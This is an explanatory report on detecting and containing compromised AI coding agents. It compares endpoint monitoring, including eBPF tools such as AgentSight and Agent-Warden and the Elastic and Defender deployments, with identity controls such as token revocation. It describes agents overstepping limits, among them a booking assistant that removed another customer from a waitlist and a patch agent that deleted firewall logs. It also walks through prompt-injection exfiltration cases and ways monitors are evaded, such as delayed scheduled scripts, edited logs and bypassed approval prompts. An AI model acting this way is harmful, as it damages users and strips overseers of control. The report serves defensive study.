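# Containing a compromised AI agent: endpoint controls and identity controls

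## How an AI agent acts through a device and through its credentials

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and call online services as well as write text. Companies use agents to write and test software, and some let them approve refunds, post transactions and change customer records.

An AI agent acts both on the device where its software runs and in remote services. On the device, which security staff call an endpoint, it reads and writes files and starts programs. An endpoint can be a laptop, a server or a container host (a machine that runs many small, separated environments). In remote services, such as a code repository or a customer database, the agent acts through credentials, which a service accepts as proof of permission. Defenders can act against a misbehaving agent in either place. Endpoint controls monitor the agent's programs, confine them,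 or cut the device off from the network. Identity controls narrow the permissions of the agent's account or credential, monitor its sign-ins, or disable it. Both kinds of control aim first at containment, which means preventing further harm before anyone repairs the cause.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends preparing and testing procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. These procedures depend on knowing what the agent did, and different actions leave different records.

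### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a company laptop to fix a failing test and then send the change to the company's code-hosting service. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how one such agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, handles a request. The program on the laptop, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's words, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model, which normally runs on OpenAI's servers. The model's output contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs the command on the laptop, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the output contains no tool call.

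The model therefore only proposes actions, and an ordinary program with the developer's permissions carries them out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to another coding agent, explains that the agent can do whatever the user can do from the command line. To fix the test, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit one and run the tests again. Each step starts a process (a running program) or reads or changes a file on the laptop.

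Many companies already record such events with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which logs activity on a device, raises alerts and can isolate the device from the network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells an EDR product, said in a March announcement that its sensor captures the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on the device, including agents. An analyst can trace a suspicious event back to the process that started it.

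To send the change to the code-hosting service, a program on the laptop connects to the service and presents an access token, a credential that is usually short-lived. The service checks the token and stores the change. If it logs that kind of event, it also records in its audit log which identity did what, and when. The laptop's record then contains the process and the connection, while the service's record contains the account and the repository.

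Some tools leave fewer traces on the laptop. Codex can offer the model a web search that runs on OpenAI's servers, so the laptop only exchanges its usual messages with OpenAI. Other tools come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If an MCP server runs in another company's cloud, the laptop's EDR records the connection but not what the server does next. Bolin adds that Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command may touch, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

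The table below assumes EDR on the laptop and services that log changes.

| Step | Record on the laptop | Record at the company's services |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Process event, with the command | None |
| Edit a source file | File event | None |
| Send the change to the code host | Process event and network connection | Audit-log entry under the token's account |
| Update a ticket through a remote MCP server | Network connection to that server | Audit-log entry at the ticketing service |
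| Search the web through the model vendor's tool | The usual connection to the vendor | None |

The harness may also keep its own record. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. This file is the fullest account of the session, but it is weaker evidence because an agent with the user's permissions may be able to edit it, unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents this. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs.

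Whether a defender can undo an agent's action also depends on whether it took place on the device or on a remote system. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

### Tokens, accounts and keys

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as the standard for generating, protecting and delivering access tokens. OAuth is also MCP's main method of authorising agents, so most of what follows applies to agents' tools as well as to ordinary web services.

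Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), a product article from a company that sells identity software, shows the contents of a sample access token. The fields identify the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the user, the agent acting for that user, and the permission granted, which here is read-only. Two more fields give the times of issue and expiry, which are an hour apart. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, so a copied token works as well as the original.

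An access token that lasts an hour is too short-lived for an agent that runs all week, so the software can also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. This spares the user from signing in again, but it also lets a thief who takes the refresh token keep obtaining access after the first access token expires. To end that access early, the defender has to revoke the credential (make it stop working before it would expire), and revocation does not always take effect immediately.

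The issuer digitally signs each token with a secret signing key, and services check the signature before they trust the token's contents. An attacker who steals one token gets the permissions written in it, but with the signing key they can make new tokens for other users and with other permissions. Cancelling the tokens already issued doesn't prevent this, so the issuer has to replace the key.

Agents also use service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. In a hypothetical example from Okta, a developer gives an agent a broad, long-lived service account so that it can query a database without repeated sign-ins. The database log then records only the service account, not the employee who asked for the query or the agent that ran it. Other automated jobs use the same account, so revoking it to stop the agent breaks them too.

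A personal account has the opposite problem, because the log may show the employee but not the agent. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity* uses RFC 8693, an OAuth specification, to distinguish impersonation, where the service cannot tell the agent from the user, from delegation, where the token identifies both. Delegation helps an investigator only if the service logs both identities, and Auth0, another identity vendor, reports that most systems log the user or the client application in a way that does not identify which agent made the decision. These companies all sell remedies for the problem. NIST has less to gain, and its draft also treats the problem as unsolved. In it, Booth and colleagues propose to explore how to link an agent's logged actions to the agent's identity, and that identity to a particular user.

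### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers, whose credentials someone has stolen, or that acts outside the authority its owner gave it.

Attackers can steer an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection. This works because the harness adds tool output to the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model may follow instructions from either source. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* describes an agent asked to summarise a vendor's contract that contains hidden instructions to collect every credential in the agent's prompt, post them to a web address and not mention doing so. The agent does this without triggering a security alert, and the summary it gives the user shows no sign of the theft.

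Filtering out such text has not worked reliably. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a study in which human testers got past all twelve of the defences they attacked. It also cites a Google survey of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. McKerchar concedes that the best-known cases are still research demonstrations, but he advises assuming that an attack on the model will succeed and using controls outside the model to limit the damage.

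An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without the agent. Valenzuela, whose team works at the security company Arctic Wolf, lists several ways to steal them, including malware that collects saved tokens and fake sign-in pages that relay a real session to the attacker. Because a token represents a completed sign-in, the thief doesn't have to enter a password or pass a second check. The Australian Signals Directorate says theft is easier when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Meanwhile, the real agent may keep working correctly, and its device may show nothing wrong.

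An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the booking but had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

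An agent's permissions can exceed the authority of the person instructing it. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider had no right to order the deletion. Neither the operating system nor a service that checks only permissions would block this.

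One kind of compromise can lead to another. The attack involving Valenzuela's contract begins with planted text and ends with stolen credentials, which the attacker can keep using even after the agent is stopped.

### Where the agent runs, and where its token is

What a defender can do depends heavily on whose machine is making the calls.

When the agent runs on a monitored device, the company can use endpoint controls to watch the agent's processes, kill them and isolate the device, and identity controls to revoke its tokens. But McKerchar names containers, short-lived virtual machines and unmanaged devices as common gaps in EDR coverage, and he tells companies to check the automated build machines on which coding agents often run.

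When the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the customer has no device to monitor. The user types a request into a browser, and the harness starts processes and edits files on the vendor's machines. The customer can examine only the process and file events that the vendor chooses to share, but it still controls the permissions it granted and the audit logs at its own services. McKerchar recommends cloud-hosted coding agents over local sandboxes because they separate the agent better from the user's files and programs. He also says that EDR is weakest for agents on hosts that the customer does not own. A company that follows his recommendation therefore isolates the agent better but can't directly monitor its processes and file edits.

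An attacker who copies the agent's token to their own machine can call the service directly, without the harness or the model, and the audit log records the calls under the agent's account. Isolating the developer's laptop does not disable the copied token. McKerchar says EDR should flag attempts to read stored credentials, so EDR on the laptop may have detected the theft, but it cannot record how the attacker then uses the token from another machine.

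The same difficulty arises without theft. *The new JML gap*, an article by SecureAuth, another identity vendor, describes a former employee whose agent keeps its tokens on a device the company does not control. Closing the employee's central account does not necessarily end access at every connected service, because the agent can keep refreshing its stored tokens. SecureAuth argues that a company cannot estimate how long revocation takes until it knows the longest refresh period among the tokens it has issued.

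### The case for the device and the case for identity

Vendors and researchers disagree about which of the two places should come first.

The strongest claim for endpoint controls comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which said when announcing Falcon Guardian in September that the endpoint is "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility." The product is meant to connect a user's prompt to the tool call that followed and to every later action on the system. A press release is weak evidence for a claim of completeness, and this one offers no measurements, but the reasoning behind the claim has independent support.

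*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a research monitoring system, gives the example of an agent that is asked to tidy up some code but plants a backdoor because of text it read on a web page. The harness's log might show a script that ran successfully, and an ordinary system monitor might show a shell writing to a file. Neither record alone is enough to distinguish the attack from the task. But the messages to the model and the resulting system events both pass through the same machine, where software can link them. A remote service receives only the finished request and a valid token, so its audit log cannot show what caused the request.

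EDR is less precise without that link to the prompt. McKerchar, who writes for a company that sells EDR, says it "sees execution, not intent." If an agent deletes the wrong directory during a legitimate task, nothing about the command is malicious, so the software has no basis for flagging it.

Okta argues for identity controls because by the time an agent's traffic reaches a firewall, the agent is already inside, with access that somebody granted. In Okta's view, the useful questions are which agent it is, who authorised it, what it can reach and how to revoke that access. An agent may move from a laptop to a vendor's cloud, or hand part of its task to another company's agent, but each protected service still has to decide whether to accept the credential. Okta therefore sees identity as the only control present wherever the agent acts. CrowdStrike's March announcement partly supports this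 argument by acknowledging that agents also work in cloud services, often with permissions nobody designed for them, and by offering separate products for those services.

A service cannot tell from a valid credential why an agent is using it. Valenzuela observes that the checks on user, device and source address can all pass while an attacker controls the agent. SecureAuth's *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action* points out that in a common design the identity provider, the system that signs users in and issues tokens, applies company policy only when it issues the token. The agent's later actions all depend on that one decision. Okta addresses this with a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks every call. The gateway reduces this weakness for calls that pass through it, but a hijacked agent could still make a harmful request that its permissions allow.

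"Wherever the agent acts" is also too broad. An agent that deletes files on a laptop presents no token to any remote service, so revoking its cloud credentials will not save the files. CrowdStrike's "complete" visibility is overstated too, because it covers only machines that carry its sensor. The defender needs device controls to stop purely local damage and identity controls to stop the use of a copied token. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when an agent on a monitored device is using valid credentials in a remote service. The defender can then isolate the machine, revoke the credentials or do both, and has to judge which will stop the harm sooner and how much legitimate work each will interrupt.

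## Recording an agent's actions from the operating system: AgentSight and Agent-Warden

A coding agent's harness may log only that a script ran, even if the script started dozens of other programs. On Linux, a monitor running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can record what those programs do. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The monitor can therefore log these actions whether or not the agent's own software reports them.

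Two research systems record an agent's actions from the operating system. AgentSight (2025) tries to link each action to the model message that caused it. Agent-Warden (September 2026) tracks the agent's processes and the files they write, without using the model's messages.

### eBPF

Both systems use eBPF (originally short for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter"), a Linux facility for loading small programs into the running kernel. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that each program runs at a hook, a designated point in the kernel. For example, an eBPF program hooked to the start of new processes can record which program each new process is running and what started it.

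A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so Linux checks each eBPF program before running it. According to *eBPF Documentation*, this check confirms that the program will not harm the system and will always finish. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes how the verifier, the component that does the check, tracks the range of values each of the program's variables could hold. A monitor that passes the check may still fail to record everything it should.

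Normally only a privileged process can load eBPF programs, so an agent running as an ordinary user can't remove a monitor that an administrator has loaded. This makes the monitor's record harder to tamper with than the session transcript. The protection is weaker on a laptop where the developer, and therefore the agent, can act as administrator.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) estimates how much a monitor in the kernel could cover. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and concludes that the kernel could observe 13 of them. The kernel would miss a tool that changes only the agent program's own memory, and it might miss work handed to a system scheduler. An actual monitor may cover fewer than 13 routes, because it records only the events its developers chose to hook. Five of the 15 routes bypass every control placed above the kernel.

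### AgentSight: linking messages to system calls

An agent encrypts its traffic with the model, so a monitor on the network cannot read it. AgentSight reads it on the device instead. The agent's program sends messages by passing readable text to SSL_write, a function in an encryption library such as OpenSSL, and receives decrypted replies through SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions and copies the text before encryption or after decryption, without changing the agent's software.

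A separate eBPF program records new processes, file activity and network connections. To limit the volume, it filters events in the kernel and keeps only those from the agent and its descendant processes.

AgentSight then joins the two streams using three clues. The process tree shows whether the agent started the program responsible, directly or through other programs. Timing shows whether the action followed a reply from the model within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The reply may also contain a filename, web address or command that reappears in the system call.

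Suppose the model's reply asks for a command that runs the login tests, and a descendant of the agent's process starts that command a fifth of a second later. All three clues connect the command to the agent. If the test program writes a temporary file 20 seconds later, under a name the model never mentioned, only the process tree connects the file to the agent.

Finally, AgentSight prompts a second language model to act as a security analyst. The model reads the joined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

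Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection attack. They asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the web page visit through the theft, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

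The other two case studies concern wasted work. In one, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop from the repeated errors. In the other, six coding agents worked on the same project, and a trace of 3,153 merged events showed them delaying each other by locking files. Each case study is a demonstration on a single set-up. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often AgentSight misses attacks or flags harmless sessions, which a company would need to know before relying on it.

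AgentSight's effect on speed is better measured. With Claude Code as the test agent, it slowed exploring a code repository by 3.4%, writing code by 4.9% and compiling by 0.4%, an average of 2.9% over tasks run three times each. In *AgentLoupe*, a paper on a competing monitor, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured AgentSight again on similar tasks and found slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5%. Neither set of figures includes the second model's analysis, which runs separately and which Zheng and colleagues describe as a challenge in both delay and cost.

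### Why intentions are hard to match with events

Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their clues together "definitively establish" which message caused which action. Two events can be close in time without one causing the other, and an agent that runs several tools at once produces overlapping events.

Delay causes a more serious problem. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent is induced to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later the system's scheduler runs the script. AgentSight's filter excludes the scheduler because it is not a descendant of the agent, and the hour's delay far exceeds the time window. They infer this failure from AgentSight's published design and list a direct comparison of the two systems as future work. The inference looks sound, since the design states both limits explicitly.

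A complete record of system events can still leave it unclear whether an agent session contained an attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 4,047 agent sessions, some harmless and some containing an attack. Each session includes both the system calls and the application's evidence (the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript). Even on the system-call measures that best separated the two groups, the typical harmless session looked like the typical malicious one. The default rules of Falco, a standard monitor for Linux servers, did barely better than guessing.

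King and colleagues then tested ten trained or prompted detectors. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen malicious session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives average scores for two of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
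| A retrieved document manipulates the agent's text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The secret copying never appears in the transcript, and the manipulated text produces no distinctive system calls. Using both kinds of evidence gave the best average score for 11 of the 12 attacks. This supports collecting both, as AgentSight does, although King and colleagues used a different tracing tool and did not test AgentSight.

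They also found it much easier to assign an event to a session than to a particular instruction. Running each session in its own container let them assign every event to the right session, and a check of 8,240 events found no mistakes. Linking events to a single tool call was harder, and they left it as an open problem.

The model's text that AgentSight records may also fail to reveal the intention. *EPISTEME* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the real reason for its answer. The EPISTEME system instead requires the agent to declare a purpose in a fixed format with every tool call, and compares that purpose with the effects the harness observes. This makes it easier to check for a mismatch, but the declaration still comes from the agent.

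### Agent-Warden: following processes and files

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks only whether a process or file is connected to the agent, without considering intention. The connection can pass through a file after the agent has exited.

It starts by marking the agent's own process, and four rules then spread the mark:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
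- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads from a marked file becomes marked.
- A marked process that ends passes its mark to its parent.

Cui and colleagues express the rules in Boolean algebra. Each process or file has a value τ, which is 1 if it has a mark and 0 if it does not. When an event carries influence from item *i* to item *j*, Agent-Warden updates one value:

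new τ*ⱼ* = old τ*ⱼ* OR old τ*ᵢ*

If a marked script (τ = 1) writes to an unmarked file (τ = 0), the file's value becomes 0 OR 1, which is 1. An event can add a mark but never remove one. The mark is attached to the kernel's internal record of the file, so it stays when the file is renamed. Agent-Warden updates nothing until an operation succeeds, so a refused write doesn't create a false connection.

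The fourth rule marks a parent process even if the parent never used anything its child produced. Cui and colleagues accept these false connections so that a short-lived helper process cannot break the trail.

Agent-Warden assumes that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel. The kernel, the eBPF verifier and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden must be trustworthy, but the agent and its harness need not be. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with ordinary user permissions, but an attacker who took over the kernel could falsify the record.

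In their main test, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a prepared task. The agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, launched a small program that read the renamed file. The monitoring script then wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden traced the whole sequence. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's application reports about itself, could not trace it past the file because nobody had set up the monitoring script to report to Langfuse.

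Cui and colleagues built two versions of Agent-Warden, one that keeps the marks in a table of process numbers and one that attaches them to the kernel's records of processes and files. They ran the test 30 times with each version on each of two kinds of processor, and inspected every graph by hand. All 120 runs produced the complete chain.

This shows that the software follows its rules reliably, but it is little evidence of coverage in ordinary use, because every run repeated the same scenario and the rules themselves defined the correct answer. Cui and colleagues did not measure how many unrelated processes would acquire a mark on a busy machine, where many programs read the same files. They also acknowledge that the monitor misses some kinds of file access and communication between programs, and that marks on files disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel clears its file records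 from memory. In one trace, Agent-Warden linked a process to a file that the agent had written tens of seconds earlier, but following a file over days would require storing the marks on disk.

Agent-Warden measured its slowdown by repeating a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On a desktop processor, the average slowdown was 0.2% for one version and 1.1% for the other, but the variation between rounds was larger than these averages. On a smaller ARM processor, it was 3.5% for both versions. These figures are not directly comparable with AgentSight's, which come from a real agent that spends much of its time waiting for the model.

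### What they record, infer and block

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from the model | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Processes | The agent and its descendants | Also unrelated processes that read a marked file |
| Files | File activity by those processes | Successful reads, writes and renames |
| Network connections | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Link between events | Inferred from the process tree, timing and matching text | Set by four fixed rules |
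| Judgement of whether an action is suspicious | Made by a second language model | None |
| Ability to block an action | None | None |

An investigator with Agent-Warden's record could show that a file came from the agent's activity, but not which request led to it. AgentSight's record might contain the request, but it would lose track of the file once an unrelated program used it. Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe combines the two methods by giving each exchange with the model its own label and passing that label through processes, files and network connections. In a test of the scheduled-script attack, it traced the later connection back to the original request. It slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often its labels are wrong.

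AgentSight and Agent-Warden report an agent's actions but do not block them. Cui and colleagues leave blocking to future work. In the README attack, AgentSight's record includes the theft, and Zheng and colleagues do not say how long after it the second model gave its verdict. A person or another program would have to act on the report by killing the agent's process or isolating the device, and by then the data may be gone.

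*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later system by some of AgentSight's developers, can block actions in the kernel. It uses eBPF to enforce rules written in advance. One example rule blocks any attempt to commit code before the tests have passed, even when the attempt comes from inside a script. ActPlane slowed agents by 1.9%, and a heavy compilation task by up to 8.4%. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

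ActPlane avoids much of the difficulty of judging intention because people decide in advance what to forbid. It can't stop a harmful action that no rule describes, and it checks only the actions its hooks intercept. When Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions, ActPlane checked seven, killing one forbidden process and allowing the other six. The remaining eight went ahead unchecked.

### When the action continues in the cloud

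Suppose a coding agent on a company server runs a command that sends a cloud provider a request to start a data-processing job. The request takes a second, and the job then runs for six hours on the provider's machines.

AgentSight would record the model's reply containing the command, the process that ran it and the connection to the provider. If the command printed a job number, the harness would add it to the next prompt, and AgentSight would record that too. Agent-Warden would record that the process came from the agent and mark any file it wrote, but would not record the connection.

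Toyoda and colleagues note that kernel records give the address of a connection without its content. A provider may receive requests to list jobs and requests to start them at the same address, so an investigator could not tell them apart from the connection alone. The command's arguments might name the script and data the agent asked to use, but they would not show what the job did. The job's processes, files and network connections pass through the kernel of a different machine, where the company has not loaded a monitor.

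If the agent later asks for the job's status, AgentSight can capture the provider's answer when the harness passes it to the model. But if the job copies customer records to an outside address and reports only that it has finished, the server has no record of the copying. If the agent downloads the results, Agent-Warden would mark the new file like any other file the agent writes and would not record that the contents came from the job.

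Killing the agent or isolating the server would not normally stop the job either, since the job no longer depends on the machine that requested it. The defender has to stop the job through the cloud provider and look for its actions in the cloud audit log. To match that log with the server's record, an investigator needs a detail that appears in both, such as the job number or the time of the request.

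## Monitoring and restricting coding agents on company computers: Elastic and Microsoft Defender

Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers an AI agent that could run commands, edit files and call MCP servers on their laptops. It then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains why EDR software does not solve this problem. The agent runs under the developer's account, inside programs the developer started, so EDR cannot distinguish the agent's commands from those the developer typed.

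EDR can use the process tree to trace a command to an agent that runs as a separate program. The process tree helps less with Cursor, the code editor in Elastic's account, because the editor contains both an agent and a terminal for the developer's own commands. An investigator who finds that Cursor downloaded and ran an unknown script may not be able to tell whether the developer wanted the script or a planted instruction led the agent to run it.

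Elastic recorded events from inside the agent's loop. Microsoft has built a similar connection into Defender, its EDR product, and uses it to block actions as well as record them.

### Agent hooks

Both companies rely on agent hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where the harness runs an outside program, such as a logging script. Agent hooks are part of the agent's own software, unlike the eBPF hooks that AgentSight uses, which are in the kernel. Cursor has hooks before and after shell commands and MCP tool calls, before the agent reads a file, and after it edits one, among others. Claude Code has an equivalent set.

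At each hook, Cursor sends the outside program a structured description of the event. At some hooks, it also pauses the action until the program returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" requires the user to confirm. These hooks can therefore be used to restrict the agent as well as monitor it.

These hooks fire only for the agent's actions, so their records distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. But they cover only the events that the agent's vendor chooses to expose. If the agent runs a script that starts twenty other programs, the hook reports only the command that started the script. Seeing those programs requires kernel-level recording.

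### What Elastic records

When the agent is about to run a project's tests, Cursor pauses the command and sends a description of it to Elastic's script of about 280 lines. The script first answers "allow", then adds a line to a log file on the laptop with the time, user, device, session, model and exact command. For other events, the line may contain a file path or the name of an MCP server. Elastic Agent, a monitoring program already installed on the company's machines, copies each new line to Elasticsearch, the company's central search database. The script deletes local log files after 30 days.

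In the version Elastic describes, the script approves every action, including harmful ones. It sends the approval before logging the action so that a logging fault cannot hold up the agent. Cursor also lets an action proceed if the hook's program crashes, unless the company configures that hook to block on failure. Elastic chose to risk missing log entries rather than block developers, because it expected them to reject a tool that slowed them down. It may add targeted blocking later.

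The script does not log prompts, model responses or file contents. An investigator can see that an agent read a password file and then ran an upload command, but not the text that led it to do so. Elastic accepts this limit, arguing that incident responders mainly need to know what the agent did.

Elastic's deployment system reported that the script was installed on every machine, but no events arrived because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts. Elastic had to prompt developers to restart the editor. Its Linux workstations had no central management system, so it used Cursor's administration console to send them a command that installs the script the first time a hook fires. This method reaches only people signed in to the company's Cursor account, not those using a personal login.

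### Searching the log

Elastic's analysts can list every command that agents ran on one laptop, look for commands that download a script and run it immediately, or find agents that read files likely to contain credentials. The last search returns many harmless results because agents routinely read such files to find connection settings. Elastic suggests comparing the number of reads on each machine with its usual level. If a laptop normally shows about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour from outside the project folder deserve attention. An attacker who needs only one key could stay well below that level.

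Other searches show how developers use the agents. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, and nearly a fifth of all events came from Cursor's command-line version, which Elastic had not expected. Agents connected to more than 300 different MCP servers, and 86% of these had only one or two users. Before the project, Elastic's list of these servers depended on what people remembered to mention. Each server is an outside party that can supply text to an agent, so the list from these searches is useful for security even when no attack is under way.

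In the first two months after the rollout in May, Elastic's own system logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. This shows that hook logging can run across a whole company, but it is little evidence of how well the logging catches attacks. Elastic does not report any attacks found this way, the share of tool calls the hooks missed, or how much the hooks slowed the agent.

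### Privacy and tampering

The log is a detailed record of how individual developers work. Elastic restricted full access to the small team that runs the system and hid the fields from its general security staff. Before the rollout, it also published an internal page explaining what the system collects, who can search it and why. Elastic says no one objected to the basic idea.

Leaving out prompts and file contents makes the logging less intrusive, but a command line can contain a password or a customer's name. Each log entry keeps the original description that Cursor sent, in case Elastic later needs a field it did not extract. Elastic does not explain how it keeps file contents out of that copy, so a company adopting the script should check what the copy contains.

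A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. On a Mac, the developer's account can also change the local log before Elastic Agent copies it. A hijacked coding agent runs under the same account, so it could make these changes too unless something else prevents it. Elastic says the system makes tampering visible across the company but does not prevent it. If a laptop stays active but its hook events stop, analysts can investigate. Elastic recommends using a separate inventory of machines with an agent installed for this check. The check would reveal a missing log but might not reveal a single deleted line.

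### How Defender finds agents and maps their reach

Defender can build such an inventory. In June, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that Defender could discover more than 20 types of local agent, including command-line tools, editors, desktop assistants and programs that run models on the device. Microsoft announced 35 more types in October, for a total of 60, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). Shteinberg says discovery works on Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation from the same month mentions only Windows.

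Defender's inventory treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows a single entry. An analyst can see from the entry that the agent is present and who uses it, but needs more detailed records to investigate one session.

Each entry also shows the MCP servers the agent connects to and settings such as automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking the user. Analysts can search for agents that have both automatic approval and access to production systems or source code. They can turn the search into a rule that raises an alert whenever a new agent matches.

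Attackers have already misused agents installed on developers' machines. Microsoft's *securing ai*, summarizing the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, describes malware called s1ngularity that hijacked AI command-line tools to search for secrets. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Turning off automatic approval only partly solves the problem. When Microsoft's security testers attacked agents, some approval prompts were ignored, and others were bypassed through a false policy planted in an agent's memory.

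Defender then maps what a compromised agent could reach. It links the agent to its device, the device to an identity, and the identity to the cloud resources it may use. In Shteinberg's example, the ChatGPT desktop app runs on a device tied to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The app has no cloud permissions of its own, but through the account it could reach stored data, virtual servers and an encryption key.

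The map helps a defender decide which agents to restrict first and which accounts to check after an attack. It shows only what an agent could access, so the defender still needs the cloud provider's audit log to learn what the agent did. The map may also miss access through a credential that Defender has not linked to the device, such as a service account key saved in a project file.

### What Defender can block

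Defender's runtime protection uses agent hooks to check for prompt injection in the user's prompt, the agent's request to use a tool, and the tool's response. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a documentation page containing hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post it to an outside address. In this example, Defender detects the instructions in the tool's response and stops the agent before any data leaves the device.

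An administrator can set the feature to block or audit mode. Audit mode records the detection and raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting with audit mode to check how accurate the detections are. Defender also prevents unauthorised changes to the setting, so it is better protected than Elastic's script against a developer with administrator rights.

The scans run briefly at fixed points, and Microsoft says they do not continuously monitor the agent's process. If a tool request passes the scan and starts a script, runtime protection does not follow each of the script's steps, although Defender's ordinary EDR functions still can. An agent can also cause harm without any injected text.

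Some agents have no suitable hooks. Appel, in a practical blog guide to setting up the feature, explains that Defender can instead inspect the traffic between some of these agents and their models. Administrators have to turn on this inspection separately, and it does not work if the agent accepts only a particular security certificate (certificate pinning) or uses HTTP/3, a newer web protocol.

Defender can discover many more agents than it can protect this way. Appel lists six agents or editor extensions covered through hooks and four covered through traffic inspection. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are on neither list, although Defender can discover both and Shteinberg had described protection for Codex as coming soon. Going by Appel's lists, Defender would include Cursor in a company's inventory but would not block instructions injected into it.

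The features have also reached different stages of release. In June, Shteinberg presented both discovery and runtime protection as previews, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, expected their full release in the second half of the year. On 28 July, Redmond Channel Partner (2026) still described runtime protection on Windows as a public preview. Microsoft's November announcement for the Ignite conference, published in *defender news*, calls runtime protection "generally available" on Windows, but with an asterisk that buyers should check. It lists Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, ChatGPT Desktop's chat mode and OpenClaw, an autonomous agent platform, among the supported agents. Microsoft's June documentation labels discovery and the map of reachable resources as previews, and the November announcement does not update their status.

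In its accounts of runtime protection, Microsoft describes the feature's functions but doesn't report how many attacks it catches or how often it interrupts harmless work. Microsoft calls the added delay minimal but gives no figure. Some outside evidence comes from Appel, who entered a demonstration prompt in Claude Code and found that Defender blocked it and raised the expected alerts. The prompt contains a fixed string of letters and digits and seems intended to confirm that the feature is on, so blocking it is little evidence of how Defender handles real attacks. One of Appel's readers reported that a prompt from Microsoft's site triggered no alert even though protection was on.

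Filters for injected text have proved unreliable, so a company should expect some injected instructions to get past Defender too, and it needs controls that limit the damage they cause.

### Sandboxes

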